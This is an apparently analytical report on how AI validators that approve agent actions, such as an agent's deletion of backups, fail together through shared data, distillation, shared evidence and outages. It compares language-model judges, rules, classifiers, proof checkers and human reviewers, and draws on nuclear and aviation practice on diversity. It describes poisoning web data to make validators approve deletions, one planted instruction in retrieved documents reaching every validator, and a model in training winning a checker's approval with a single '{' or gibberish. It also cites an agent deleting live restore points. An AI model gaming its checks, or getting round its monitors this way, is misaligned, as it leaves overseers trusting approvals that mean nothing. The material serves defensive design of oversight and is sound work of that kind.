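| Verification method | Learned judgement, fixed rules or proofs | No |
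| What the check is made against | The model's own expectations, a written policy or the real requirement | No |

### Training data

Developers collect most of their training text from the public web, so some overlap is almost unavoidable. OpenAI reported in 2020 that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix for GPT-3. Meta reported in 2023 that the same archive supplied 67% of the mix for its first Llama models.

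The leading developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures. Even among open-weight models, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. One exception is a Swiss national model, whose makers released the data and training code along with the weights. For most current models, outsiders have to infer how much their training data overlaps. Two companies that start from the same archive may keep different pages and add different private data, so their training sets may still differ.

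Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes at similar rates. Ghanem attributes this to bad habits that the models learned from the same public code. That is plausible, but C makes certain memory errors easy for anyone, so the models might have made many of these mistakes even with separate training data. The study also tested the models on writing code rather than checking it, and a model may be able to spot a flaw that it often produces.

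Shared data also lets an attacker influence several validators at once. Ghanem reports that Carlini and colleagues showed it is practical to poison, at modest cost, the huge datasets used to train these models. For instance, someone might fill public forums with advice that directories named "active" hold only temporary files. If several developers trained models on those pages, the models could all become more willing to approve the deletion in the backup example.

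In one test Ghanem proposes, researchers use the same route harmlessly by planting a distinctive statement, called a canary, in public sources and later checking which models repeat it. If two models repeat it, both probably learned from those sources, although one may have picked it up from the other's outputs.

### Lineage and distillation

Training a strong model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start with someone else's open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A model can therefore get its starting weights from one company and much of its behaviour from another.

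In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on text that R1 generated. If an operator builds a panel from R1, an ordinary Llama model and DeepSeek's R1-trained version of that Llama model, the third model is related to both of the others. A count of vendors would group it with R1 but treat it as independent of Llama.

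Distillation is harder to trace when the teacher's developer hasn't agreed to it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. The accusation matters for validators because these companies make some of the main alternatives to the closed American models. But it doesn't establish how similar the models are, because a model may learn a few skills from Claude's answers without also learning to miss the same dangerous commands.

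Sometimes the only sign that two models may share an origin is in their outputs. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that a Google model and a Writer model gave almost identical wrong answers.

Shared ancestry also helps attackers. Ghanem cites work by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, depending on how similar the models' structures were. An attacker who can't experiment on an operator's closed validator might therefore develop such inputs on a related open-weight model.

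### Training procedure, tools and standards

After learning from raw text, a model goes through further training that shapes how it answers, what it refuses and how cautious it is. Ghanem expects models that share this stage to have similar habits, and cites a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised their own writing and scored it more favourably than human annotators did. Choosing another vendor avoids much of this overlap, but vendors test their models on many of the same public benchmarks, which gives them a reason to improve at the same tasks. In Kohli's experiment, judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones.

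The operator creates much of the overlap in tools and context. An operator that buys three models may give them all the same instructions, search results and scanner report. An instruction planted in one retrieved document can then reach all three.

Some of this sharing is deliberate. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a voting protocol in which every validator must receive the same package of system state, evidence and policy. If the packages differ, the validators reject the proposal or abstain. This prevents the system from adding up verdicts on different questions, but a mistake in the evidence also reaches every validator. In the backup example, the package could include the agent's statement that the directory is obsolete. One remedy would be to keep the proposed command identical but let each validator gather some of the evidence itself, for example by listing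 the directory's contents.

Adding a rule-based validator would change the verification method, but replacing one language model with another changes neither the method nor the standard that the check applies. Ghanem distinguishes three possible standards. In the backup example, a validator may check whether the deletion seems sensible in its own judgment, whether the written policy allows it, or whether the company could still recover its data afterwards, which is the only one of the three that concerns what the company needs.

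### What an outsider can detect

When the weights of two models are public, outsiders can compare them directly. Training normally starts from random weights, so two separately trained models have very different weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. Outsiders can't compare closed models this way, because customers see only the model's text and sometimes a few probabilities.

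*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses only queries to test whether one model descends from another. It samples replies from both models and checks whether their patterns are more similar than those of unrelated models. The method found 80–90% of the models that descended from a given parent, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

The share of correct matches would fall if related pairs were rare. Suppose a test finds 85% of related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones. If half of all pairs are related, about 94% of its matches are correct. If only one pair in 20 is related, about 47% are correct. An operator who screens a large catalogue of models should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate.

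Other tests need the cooperation of the suspected parent's developer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models' tendency to remember text from late in training better than earlier text. The test uses prompting to estimate the probability a model assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then checks whether those probabilities rise with the order in which the parent was trained on them. Because that order is random, an unrelated model should not show the pattern.

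Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. But only someone who knows the order of the parent model's training data can run the test, and the developers of closed models don't disclose that order.

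*Stemma* (2026) falls between these two tests. It needs the parent's logits, the scores used to pick a model's next word, but only ordinary text from the other model. An operator could use it to check whether a commercial validator descends from a known open-weight model, but not to compare two closed models whose vendors withhold the logits. The method also assumes that nobody has changed the model or its interface to evade detection, which a company hiding its model's origin would have a motive to do.

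Two models can still overlap a good deal when any of these tests finds no link between them. *Stemma* counts two models as unrelated if neither they nor their underlying models are linked by derivation, however similar their training was. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* checks for light customisation such as fine-tuning. Both tests could classify two closed models as unrelated even if the models had learned from much the same web pages.

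A positive result also doesn't show how often two models fail together. A parent and its fine-tuned descendant might differ on the one kind of fault that the descendant's developer trained it to catch. Conversely, the two most correlated judges in Kohli's panel came from rival companies and had no publicly known common base model. Common data or ancestry is therefore a good reason to suspect correlated errors, but the size of the correlation has to be measured from both models' verdicts on the same probe set.

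### Silent updates and resold models

Test results also go out of date. An FSB consultation draft from June 2026 warns that suppliers may change the models behind their AI products without adequate notice. It adds that a new version can perform worse and that returning to the old one can be difficult or impossible. Two validators that made different mistakes in the spring might make similar ones in the autumn because one vendor has retrained its model on the other's outputs. Their individual scores could even improve meanwhile. Ghanem recommends measuring independence again after every update, which operators can do only if they know an update has happened.

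A product's brand may also hide whose model it uses. Cursor, the agent in the PocketOS case, was running on Anthropic's Claude. An operator who had asked Claude to approve Cursor's commands would have had two vendors but possibly only one model. Likewise, a company that sells a specialised "security reviewer" or "compliance checker" may supply only instructions and an interface for another company's model.

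Duplicates are especially harmful under majority rule. Suppose an operator has three validators that appear to be independent and each miss 10% of flawed items. The operator would expect a majority vote to miss 2.8%. But if two of the validators use the same model and always return the same verdict, those two decide every vote, and the ensemble misses 10%. If any validator can veto an item, the same duplication raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%, so the third validator still helps.

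An operator can ask vendors which models their products use and require notice of changes. If a vendor answers wrongly or late, the operator may still detect a change by running a fixed set of test items at regular intervals, because a sudden shift in a validator's verdicts suggests that the underlying model has changed. But these tests could easily miss an update that affects verdicts only on rare kinds of fault.

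### Outages and shared misjudgements

Validators that depend on the same suppliers may go offline or make misjudgements at the same time. An outage is obvious because the verdicts don't arrive, but Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* stresses, in its account of AI "monocultures", that a shared misjudgement looks like a successful check.

Protecting against one of these risks may not reduce the other. Running the same open-weight model on two clouds keeps one copy available if either cloud fails, but both copies miss the same kinds of errors. Two different models on one cloud may catch each other's mistakes, but both stop if that cloud fails. The FSB's 2025 report notes that closed models may tie customers to the vendor's infrastructure, whereas customers can run open-weight models on their own machines.

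Whether separate hosting reduces stoppages depends on the voting rule. Suppose three validators are each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If they share a host, they are all down together 0.5% of the time, and no proposal can get through. On three independent hosts, at least two are down only about 0.0075% of the time, so a majority vote is almost always possible. But if all three must approve, work stops whenever any one of them is down, which happens about 1.5% of the time, or three times as often as with a shared host.

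To choose how many approvals an action needs, He and Yu set a separate limit for each of the two risks. The first limit is on how many working validators might approve the same flawed proposal. The second is on how many might fail to approve a sound proposal because they reject it, abstain or don't answer in time. Each limit allows a small chance that the true number is higher.

Suppose an operator has seven validators, none controlled by an attacker (He and Yu count attacker-controlled validators separately). In 999 of 1,000 cases, at most three approve the same flawed proposal, so the operator should require at least four approvals. Also in 999 of 1,000 cases, at most two fail to approve a sound proposal, which leaves at least five approvals. The operator can therefore set the threshold at four or five.

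If four of the seven validators move to a cloud that is down 0.5% of the time, the operator can count on only three approvals for a sound proposal, and no threshold meets both requirements. The same happens if a shared ancestor raises the number of validators that might approve a flawed proposal together from three to five, because the threshold would have to be at least six. In He and Yu's model, adding validators helps only if it measurably reduces one of these concentrations. They regard using different models, prompts and providers as a possible way to do that, but not as proof that it has been done.

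Many systems switch to a backup model when their usual one doesn't respond. If two validators from different vendors share a backup, an outage that affects both leaves the operator with one model casting both votes. The operator may not notice, because verdicts still arrive as usual.

Financial authorities have paid more attention to firms' dependence on AI suppliers than to shared errors. The FSB's 2025 report, which drew on 28 responses to a survey of its members, found that many authorities asked firms about their use of outside AI suppliers, but few collected data on whether AI was making firms behave alike. It also found little sign that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

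The FSB's June 2026 draft lists three separate risks: disruption at a supplier, concentration among suppliers, and similar behaviour by firms that use the same models. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The final version, published in October, contains 12 voluntary practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), one is for firms to consider concentration in the supply chain and how they would keep operating if a supplier failed.

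When the FSB writes about similar behaviour, it mainly means many firms buying or selling at the same time. Its concern applies to validators too, since a popular validator that misses a flaw at one bank may miss it at every bank that uses the validator. But the measures of concentration the FSB proposes, such as the number of critical services that depend on one provider and the cost of switching, are better suited to assessing the risk of outages. They can't show whether two validators miss the same flawed items.

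## Combining rule-based, trained and language-model validators

Adding another vendor's language model to a panel provides a second opinion reached in much the same way, while adding a set of rules changes how the check works. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* compared the two options for checking agent actions, using three Anthropic models as judges, a fourth judge recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AgentTrust's 174 text patterns as the rules. Of 560 actions labelled for blocking, 32 got past all three Anthropic judges. The fourth judge stopped 13 of those 32, and the rules stopped 28.

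The correlations between misses also show that changing the type of validator added much more independence in this test than changing the vendor, which added little. The median phi was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. A judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, fitted this pattern, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the other judges and 0.06 with the rules.

In these figures, a request for human review counts as a miss, which is right if nobody is there to answer it. If such requests count as catches, only 26 actions get past all three Anthropic judges. GPT-5.5 catches 21 of them and the rules catch 22. Eight of GPT-5.5's 21 catches are requests for review, which it made far more often than the other judges.

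The study did not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Each pair had only 7 to 14 joint misses, too few to rule out a moderate link. Within the separate collections of actions, rules and judges tended to miss the same items somewhat more often than they would if they failed independently, although the excess could easily be chance. AgentTrust's developers had also tuned or patched the rules on two of the three collections, which together supplied 473 of the 560 actions. Every validator missed most of the 558 risky shell scripts from another team, and the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible.

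Few other studies have measured error correlations between types of validator. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards, some trained and some not, around one model and could not show that any pair failed independently.

### Coverage and independence

An independent second validator adds little if it can't detect most of the flaws. Suppose a language model misses 10% of flaws, and a set of rules catches 99% of flaws in the 60% of cases it covers and none elsewhere. On their own, the rules miss 40.6% of flaws. If either validator can veto an action, the share of flaws that gets past both depends on how many of the model's misses are in cases the rules cover.

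| Where the model's misses fall | Covered flaws it misses | Uncovered flaws it misses | Missed by both | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 4.06% | 0 |
| Mostly where rules apply | 15% | 2.5% | 1.09% | −0.20 |
| Mostly where no rule applies | 2.5% | 21.25% | 8.5% | 0.30 |

In the first row the validators are independent, but the pair still misses 4.06% of flaws, almost all of which no rule covers. Replacing the rule-based validator with a second language model that also missed 10% of flaws would give the same miss rate if the phi between the two models were 0.34, the average Scarinci and colleagues found between models from different developers. An independent validator with modest coverage may therefore add no more to an ensemble than a correlated one with full coverage.

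If the rules caught every flaw in the area they cover, the first row's joint miss rate would fall only to 4%. Extending their coverage from 60% to 80% of flaws would roughly halve the rate, to 2.1%.

The extra rules also have to catch actions that the language model misses. One of the three collections in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* contains 87 actions to block in areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software deployment. AgentTrust's default rules don't target these areas, and they missed 52.9% of the actions, compared with about 6% in the other two collections. An additional pack of cloud rules reduced the overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But it added nothing to any panel of three judges, because the judges already blocked the actions it newly caught.

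A crude list of 50 patterns, by contrast, missed 86% of the 560 actions on its own but caught two or three of the actions that each panel missed. An operator who writes new rules should therefore start with the flaws that the language models miss, even if the rules have larger gaps elsewhere.

### Rules that reject and models that accept

Rules and language models also tend to make different kinds of error. In mathematics, a rule-based validator extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, often because of the format. For example, a rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours".

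*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the same tendency. In one study it cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language-model judges will also approve a response that consists of a single colon.

A language model's verdict can also depend on details that should not matter. Ghanem cites a study in which trivial renaming in a program reversed GPT-4's judgement of the program's security in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

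The tendency has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a validator errs towards accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it. Software tests are also rules, but they accept any program whose faults they don't trigger. In one audit, an attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. One maths checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

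Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based validator with a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. An answer passed if either validator approved it, so the pair accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone. Over 98% of the answers the pair accepted were still correct. A model trained using the pair's verdicts averaged 57.3% on maths tests, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone.

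When one approval is enough, however, the pair misses whatever either validator misses. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the small language model to make it a more accurate checker. The model being trained then learned to get its approval with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long strings of gibberish. For deleting a backup, where a miss does more harm than a delay, the operator would do better to give each validator a veto and accept the rule-based validator's false alarms.

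Both types relied on the same answer key, so adding another type of validator that uses it can't correct errors in the key. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were wrong.

### Static analysers and language-model reviewers

Research on code review shows in more detail which flaws each type of validator misses. A static analyser examines a program without running it. For example, it might trace data from where an attacker can enter it, such as a web form, to where it could do harm, such as a database command.

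In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Snyk Code and several AI reviewers on 20 web applications with 108 known flaws. The table compares one of these reviewers, Claude Code's built-in security review running Anthropic's Opus 5, with three possible partners. Its expected numbers and correlations are derived from the published counts.

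| Partner for Opus 5 | Missed by partner | Missed by Opus 5 | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, same developer and tool | 35 | 23 | 7 | 21 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's tool | 73 | 23 | 16 | 19 | 0.17 |
| Snyk Code | 19 | 23 | 4 | 7 | 0.18 |

Snyk Code found 16 of the 23 flaws that Opus 5 missed, GPT-5.6 Terra found four, and Sonnet 5 found two. GPT-5.6 Terra's phi with Opus 5 was as low as Snyk Code's, but it added few detections because it missed two-thirds of all the flaws.

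This comparison probably understates what a second vendor's model can contribute. A reviewer got credit only if it located a flaw to within two lines, and OpenAI's tool often pointed a few lines above the flaw. When the tool ran a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the right file for 80 flaws but the right lines for only 34. A validator that only has to block the code wouldn't need the exact line.

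Some of Snyk Code's contribution came from gaps in the instructions to Opus 5. Claude Code's security review instructs the model to ignore one class of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues replaced these instructions with a general request for an audit and repeated the test on 19 of the applications. Opus 5 then missed 12 of 105 flaws instead of 22. Snyk Code caught only five of those 12, and phi rose to 0.39. Together, the two tools missed seven of 105 flaws, about the same share as the seven of 108 they missed with the original instructions. Snyk Code therefore added much less once Opus 5 had better instructions, although this result comes from a single run.

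The two types still had different strengths. Snyk Code found all 16 path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended directory. It found none of the three flaws that let users change data without permission, while Claude Code found two or three of them, depending on the model and settings. Both did badly on flaws where harmful data passed from a server into a web page, and three of the seven flaws that both missed were of this kind.

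All the authors work for Snyk, and models from the same families as the AI reviewers helped plant some of the flaws. It also isn't clear that Snyk Code is purely rule-based. Tal and colleagues call it deterministic, and it gave identical results in three runs, but a learned model can also be deterministic. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) describes Snyk Code as using machine learning.

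Results differ in other comparisons about which type is better. Gnieciak and Szandala tested three analysers and three language models, all now old, on 63 flaws. The language models had F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are right, of 0.75 to 0.80, and the analysers 0.26 to 0.55. However, the models' reports were noisier. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the analyser Semgrep found none of four known flaws in web plug-ins, while a language-model method found three.

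How well the analyser Bandit performs depends on the test. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), it beat agents built on open models, which had false-positive rates of 49% to 90%. But in *Recall Without Discrimination*, Rajan (2026) cites a study of real flaws in Python programs in which Bandit detected only 5.3% and the best analyser 10.8%. The worked example assumes that a rule set covers 60% of flaws, but an operator would have to test a rule set on the flaws that matter to know its real coverage.

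A validator's overall total can be nearly correct even when it misclassifies many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, examined 1,080 programs written by language models and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep classed 60% as secure, but it classified only 65% of the programs correctly.

### Trained classifiers

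A trained classifier learns which features of its examples go with each label, and those features may have little to do with the policy it is supposed to enforce. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that keeps personal data for 400 days although a rule requires deletion within 90. A guard model, a classifier fine-tuned to screen text, correctly flags the case, but it still flags it when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

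Every guard the researchers tested had this weakness. Some never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does, and it cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers swapped the clause for one that allowed the conduct. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem. In the backup example, a classifier might react the same way to the words "delete" and "backups" under any retention policy.

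On cases about regulations, four guard models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.09 to 0.27 at their normal settings, while a general model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.83. After Sadhu and colleagues reset the decision thresholds using a few labelled examples, the guards scored 0.58 to 0.80 and the general model 0.82. Most of the gap therefore came from badly placed thresholds. An operator can easily correct these, but a new threshold doesn't make a guard's output depend on the rule.

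Classifiers can also fail when real cases differ from their training data. Rajan cites a model that detects flaws in code. Its F1 score fell from 0.68 on one test set to 0.03 on a more realistic one.

However, some classifiers are harder to fool than general language models. Huang and colleagues tested maths checkers with several kinds of deceptive answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and planted instructions. A classifier called xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of answers in any of the six kinds they highlight, while one general model accepted 77.9% of answers with a fake explanation. The researchers suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict gives an attacker more to influence, whereas xVerify returns only the verdict. Another model they trained against xVerify did not learn to exploit it.

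A classifier's independence from a language-model judge depends partly on the models used to build it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their checker from DeepSeek's R1-trained version of an Alibaba Qwen model, so it could share weaknesses with both families. If a language model labels the training examples, the classifier may also learn that model's blind spots. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* did not include a fine-tuned classifier, so it can't show whether one would fail more like the rules or the judges.

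Rules can also have the same blind spots as the model they check if that model wrote them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. These defects soon become obvious because correct work fails, but when a test misses a mistake the model habitually makes, the faulty work passes and no failure reveals the gap.

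### Proof checkers

A language model can write a proof that a program has some property, and a separate program, the proof checker, then checks each step against fixed rules. The checker rejects the proof if the reasoning contains an error, however persuasive the model is, so having the model write the proof does not weaken the check.

Having experts write such proofs by hand is too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Having a model write the proofs could be much cheaper.

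A proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that rules out crashes from memory errors for inputs up to a set size gives no assurance about larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. Ghanem notes that the seL4 proof also rests on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system.

The specification, which states the property to be proved, remains a shared weak point. Suppose the database agent has to prove that its command deletes nothing outside /backups/. A command that deletes the live restore points meets this condition, so even a perfect checker would accept the proof. The company needed a different condition, such as one requiring that a recent, usable backup remain. If one model writes both the command and the specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

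Faulty specifications are common even in published test sets. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof that reported 4,833 problems. Some of the statements were vacuous, which can happen when a statement's conditions can never all hold, making it true but inapplicable to any real case. They also cite a study of a system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

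The operator can reduce this risk by having someone other than the agent write the specification, and by checking that the specification rules out the known destructive commands in the probe set used to test the validators.

### Human reviewers

People can recognise when a specification requires the wrong thing. Ghanem argues that when a policy permits harm, only the people the system serves can decide what the policy should have required. That makes a human reviewer valuable even where automated validators apply the policy more accurately.

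Ghanem also expects a model's errors to correlate less with people's errors than with another model's, because people learn from different experience and have different aims. The evidence is indirect. Small input changes that reliably fool learned classifiers affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less.

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first can easily lose this independence. Suppose a language model misses 10% of flawed actions and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of flawed actions get past both. If the reviewer instead sees the model's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that the model missed, and 6% of flawed actions get past both.

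Research on automation suggests this is a real danger. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training and instructions do little to prevent it. In a study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

One remedy is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on AI when they had to form their own view first. Ghanem also recommends planting known flaws in the material under review, which keeps the reviewer attentive and shows how many flaws they miss.

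People who review only the actions a model has flagged can correct its false alarms but will never see its misses. To find the misses, they would also need to review some of the actions the model approved, chosen at random or because the consequences could be severe.

Finally, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the agent. For payment approvals, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) treats three judges that read the same invoice e-mail as a single monitor, because one forged document can fool all of them. If each judge reads a different source, the forgery fools only one. Human reviewers should also check the directory themselves instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

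## How nuclear plants, aircraft and Ethereum require diversity

Nuclear engineers also try not to rely on a single source of evidence. A reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, may measure both neutron levels and pressure, so that a surge in pressure triggers it even if the neutron reading is wrong. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), calls this signal diversity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for this and other kinds of diversity in a plant's controls. Aircraft manufacturing and the Ethereum blockchain also require diversity, despite having only a few suppliers.

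### Nuclear control systems

Early protection systems used analogue electronics, and engineers could usually assume that any shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion. That assumption doesn't hold for software, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. In 1993 the NRC approved a requirement that applicants work out, under realistic assumptions, what would happen if a shared failure hit the protection system during each event in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection that the same failure is unlikely to disable. The control room must also have manual controls and displays that are independent of the safety computers.

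This analysis doesn't require an estimate of how likely the shared failure is, so an operator of AI validators could use it without knowing anything about the models' ancestry. For the database agent, the operator would assume that every language-model validator approves deleting the live restore points, then ask what else would save the data. If nothing would, the company needs another kind of protection, such as a copy of the backups that the agent can't reach.

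Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, signal, software and human (different people doing the work). Preckshot warns that using different manufacturers doesn't guarantee diversity, because two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Preckshot also doubts the value of "aspect" diversity, in which one system shuts the reactor down by switching a current on and another by switching it off. In software, a programmer can turn one version into the other with a single instruction. Asking the same language model first whether an action is safe and then whether it is unsafe may provide similarly superficial diversity.

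The 1993 requirement didn't specify how much diversity is enough. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared with NRC staff, proposed a scoring method with seven attributes and 25 criteria.

| Attribute | Criterion worth the most | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | 1.00 |
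| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | 0.87 |
| Logic (formerly "software") | Different algorithms and program structure | 0.73 |
| Life cycle (formerly "human") | Different design companies | 0.68 |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processor architectures | 0.64 |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms for the safety action | 0.60 |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different makers of fundamentally different designs | 0.25 |

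Each attribute has three or four criteria, ranked by how effective they are thought to be. The scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four criteria, or 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 for three. The assessor adds up the scores for the criteria that a design meets and multiplies the sum by the attribute's weight.

One worked example scores a typical protection system that relies on different functions and signals. Its score is the sum of 0.83 × 0.60 for function, 0.83 × 0.87 for signal, and an automatic credit of 0.4 × 0.73 for logic, because different functions need different algorithms. The total is 1.52. Dividing this by 2.71, the average for 15 existing strategies, gives a normalised score of 0.56, well below the recommended threshold of 1.0. A Westinghouse backup system scored 1.07, and a backup proposed for another American reactor scored 1.24.

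Choosing a different technology has by far the largest effect. It scores 0.50 itself, and automatic credit for different architectures, manufacturers, design teams and programs adds about 1.93, though the assessor can remove any credit that doesn't apply. The total is 2.43, or 0.90 when normalised. Choosing a different design company scores only 0.48, or 0.18 when normalised, including automatic credit for different designers and testers. These scores fit the finding that rules add more to a panel of language models than another vendor's model does, but they aren't independent evidence for it because they rest on engineers' habits and judgement.

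The weights measure how often the 15 strategies used each kind of difference. Signal diversity, for example, has a weight of 0.87 because the strategies used its three criteria 39 times out of a possible 45. The NRC assumes that engineers most often use what works best, but the calculation includes no failure rates to test this. The weight for manufacturers is low partly because the counting method assumes that one system could meet all four manufacturer criteria at once. If the NRC had treated these criteria as alternatives, as it did for design, the weight would have been 1.00. The threshold is an average, so some of the strategies used to set it must fall below it.

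The Westinghouse score shows that the method roughly agrees with regulators' past decisions, but not that systems with higher scores fail together less often. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* that there was still no agreed way to model software reliability in nuclear plants. They also point out that adding diversity against every possible shared failure is expensive, although some of these failures barely change the risk of damage to the reactor core.

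NRC staff enforce the requirement when they review licence applications. Their guidance is *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which, as NRC staff have noted, refers to the 2010 scoring report. An applicant must document its design in enough detail for the staff to judge it. An operator of AI validators can't require that of vendors. It could score its panel's signal diversity, since it decides what evidence each validator sees, but it would have to guess how far the models' training and internal workings differ.

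### The beta factor

Engineers who need a probability, which the NRC's score does not provide, often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect the whole group. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and beta is 10%, the whole group fails once in 10,000 attempts. Two independent pumps would fail together only once in a million attempts.

The two validators in the running example have a beta of about 0.33, because each misses 40 flawed items, 13 of which the other also misses.

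Beta is hard to estimate when shared failures are rare. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) discusses a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events. A single component failed in 35 of them, and two failed together in the other. No event involved all four, so any estimate of how often all four will fail together depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. An analyst who initially expected 0.5% of failure events to involve all four would estimate beta at about 0.4%. One who initially treated failures of one, two, three and four components as equally likely would estimate about 8.5%, roughly 20 times as high.

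Partial-beta methods use a checklist to fill this gap. An assessor rates the system on several defences against shared failure, such as physical separation, differences in design, staff training and protection from heat and damp. Each rating adds a set amount to the estimate of beta. For example, suppose a checklist covers four defences, and each adds 0.5% if it is strong and 5% if it is absent. A system with three strong defences and one missing would have an estimated beta of 6.5%. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for estimating beta.

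The contributions have to come from experience with similar equipment, and AI models have a much shorter record than pumps and relays. The obvious checklist items may also predict little, as was the case for sharing a developer in Kohli's panel.

Language-model validators fail often enough for an operator to count their shared failures. A validator with a 10% miss rate will miss about 300 of 3,000 flawed test items, which is enough to estimate how often another validator misses the same ones. A checklist is more useful for faults that are too rare or too varied to test in large numbers.

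A pairwise beta, like a pairwise correlation, doesn't determine how larger groups fail. This is why *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) could calibrate 31 different failure models to the same beta.

### Flight computers

An airliner's flight computers turn the pilot's movements into commands for the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus and Boeing both use several computers, but they vary different things, as the NRC describes in its survey of other industries.

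| Aircraft and year of certification | What differs | What stays common |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, 1988 | Suppliers, processors, control rules, software teams and programming languages | The requirements that each computer shares with its monitor |
| Airbus A340, 1992 | Processors, control rules, software teams and coding methods | One company supplied both systems |
| Boeing 777, 1995 | Three types of processor and three compilers | Supplier, software team, source code and type of data bus |
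| Airbus A380, 2007 | Processors, control rules, software teams and programming languages | The first supplier part-owns the second |

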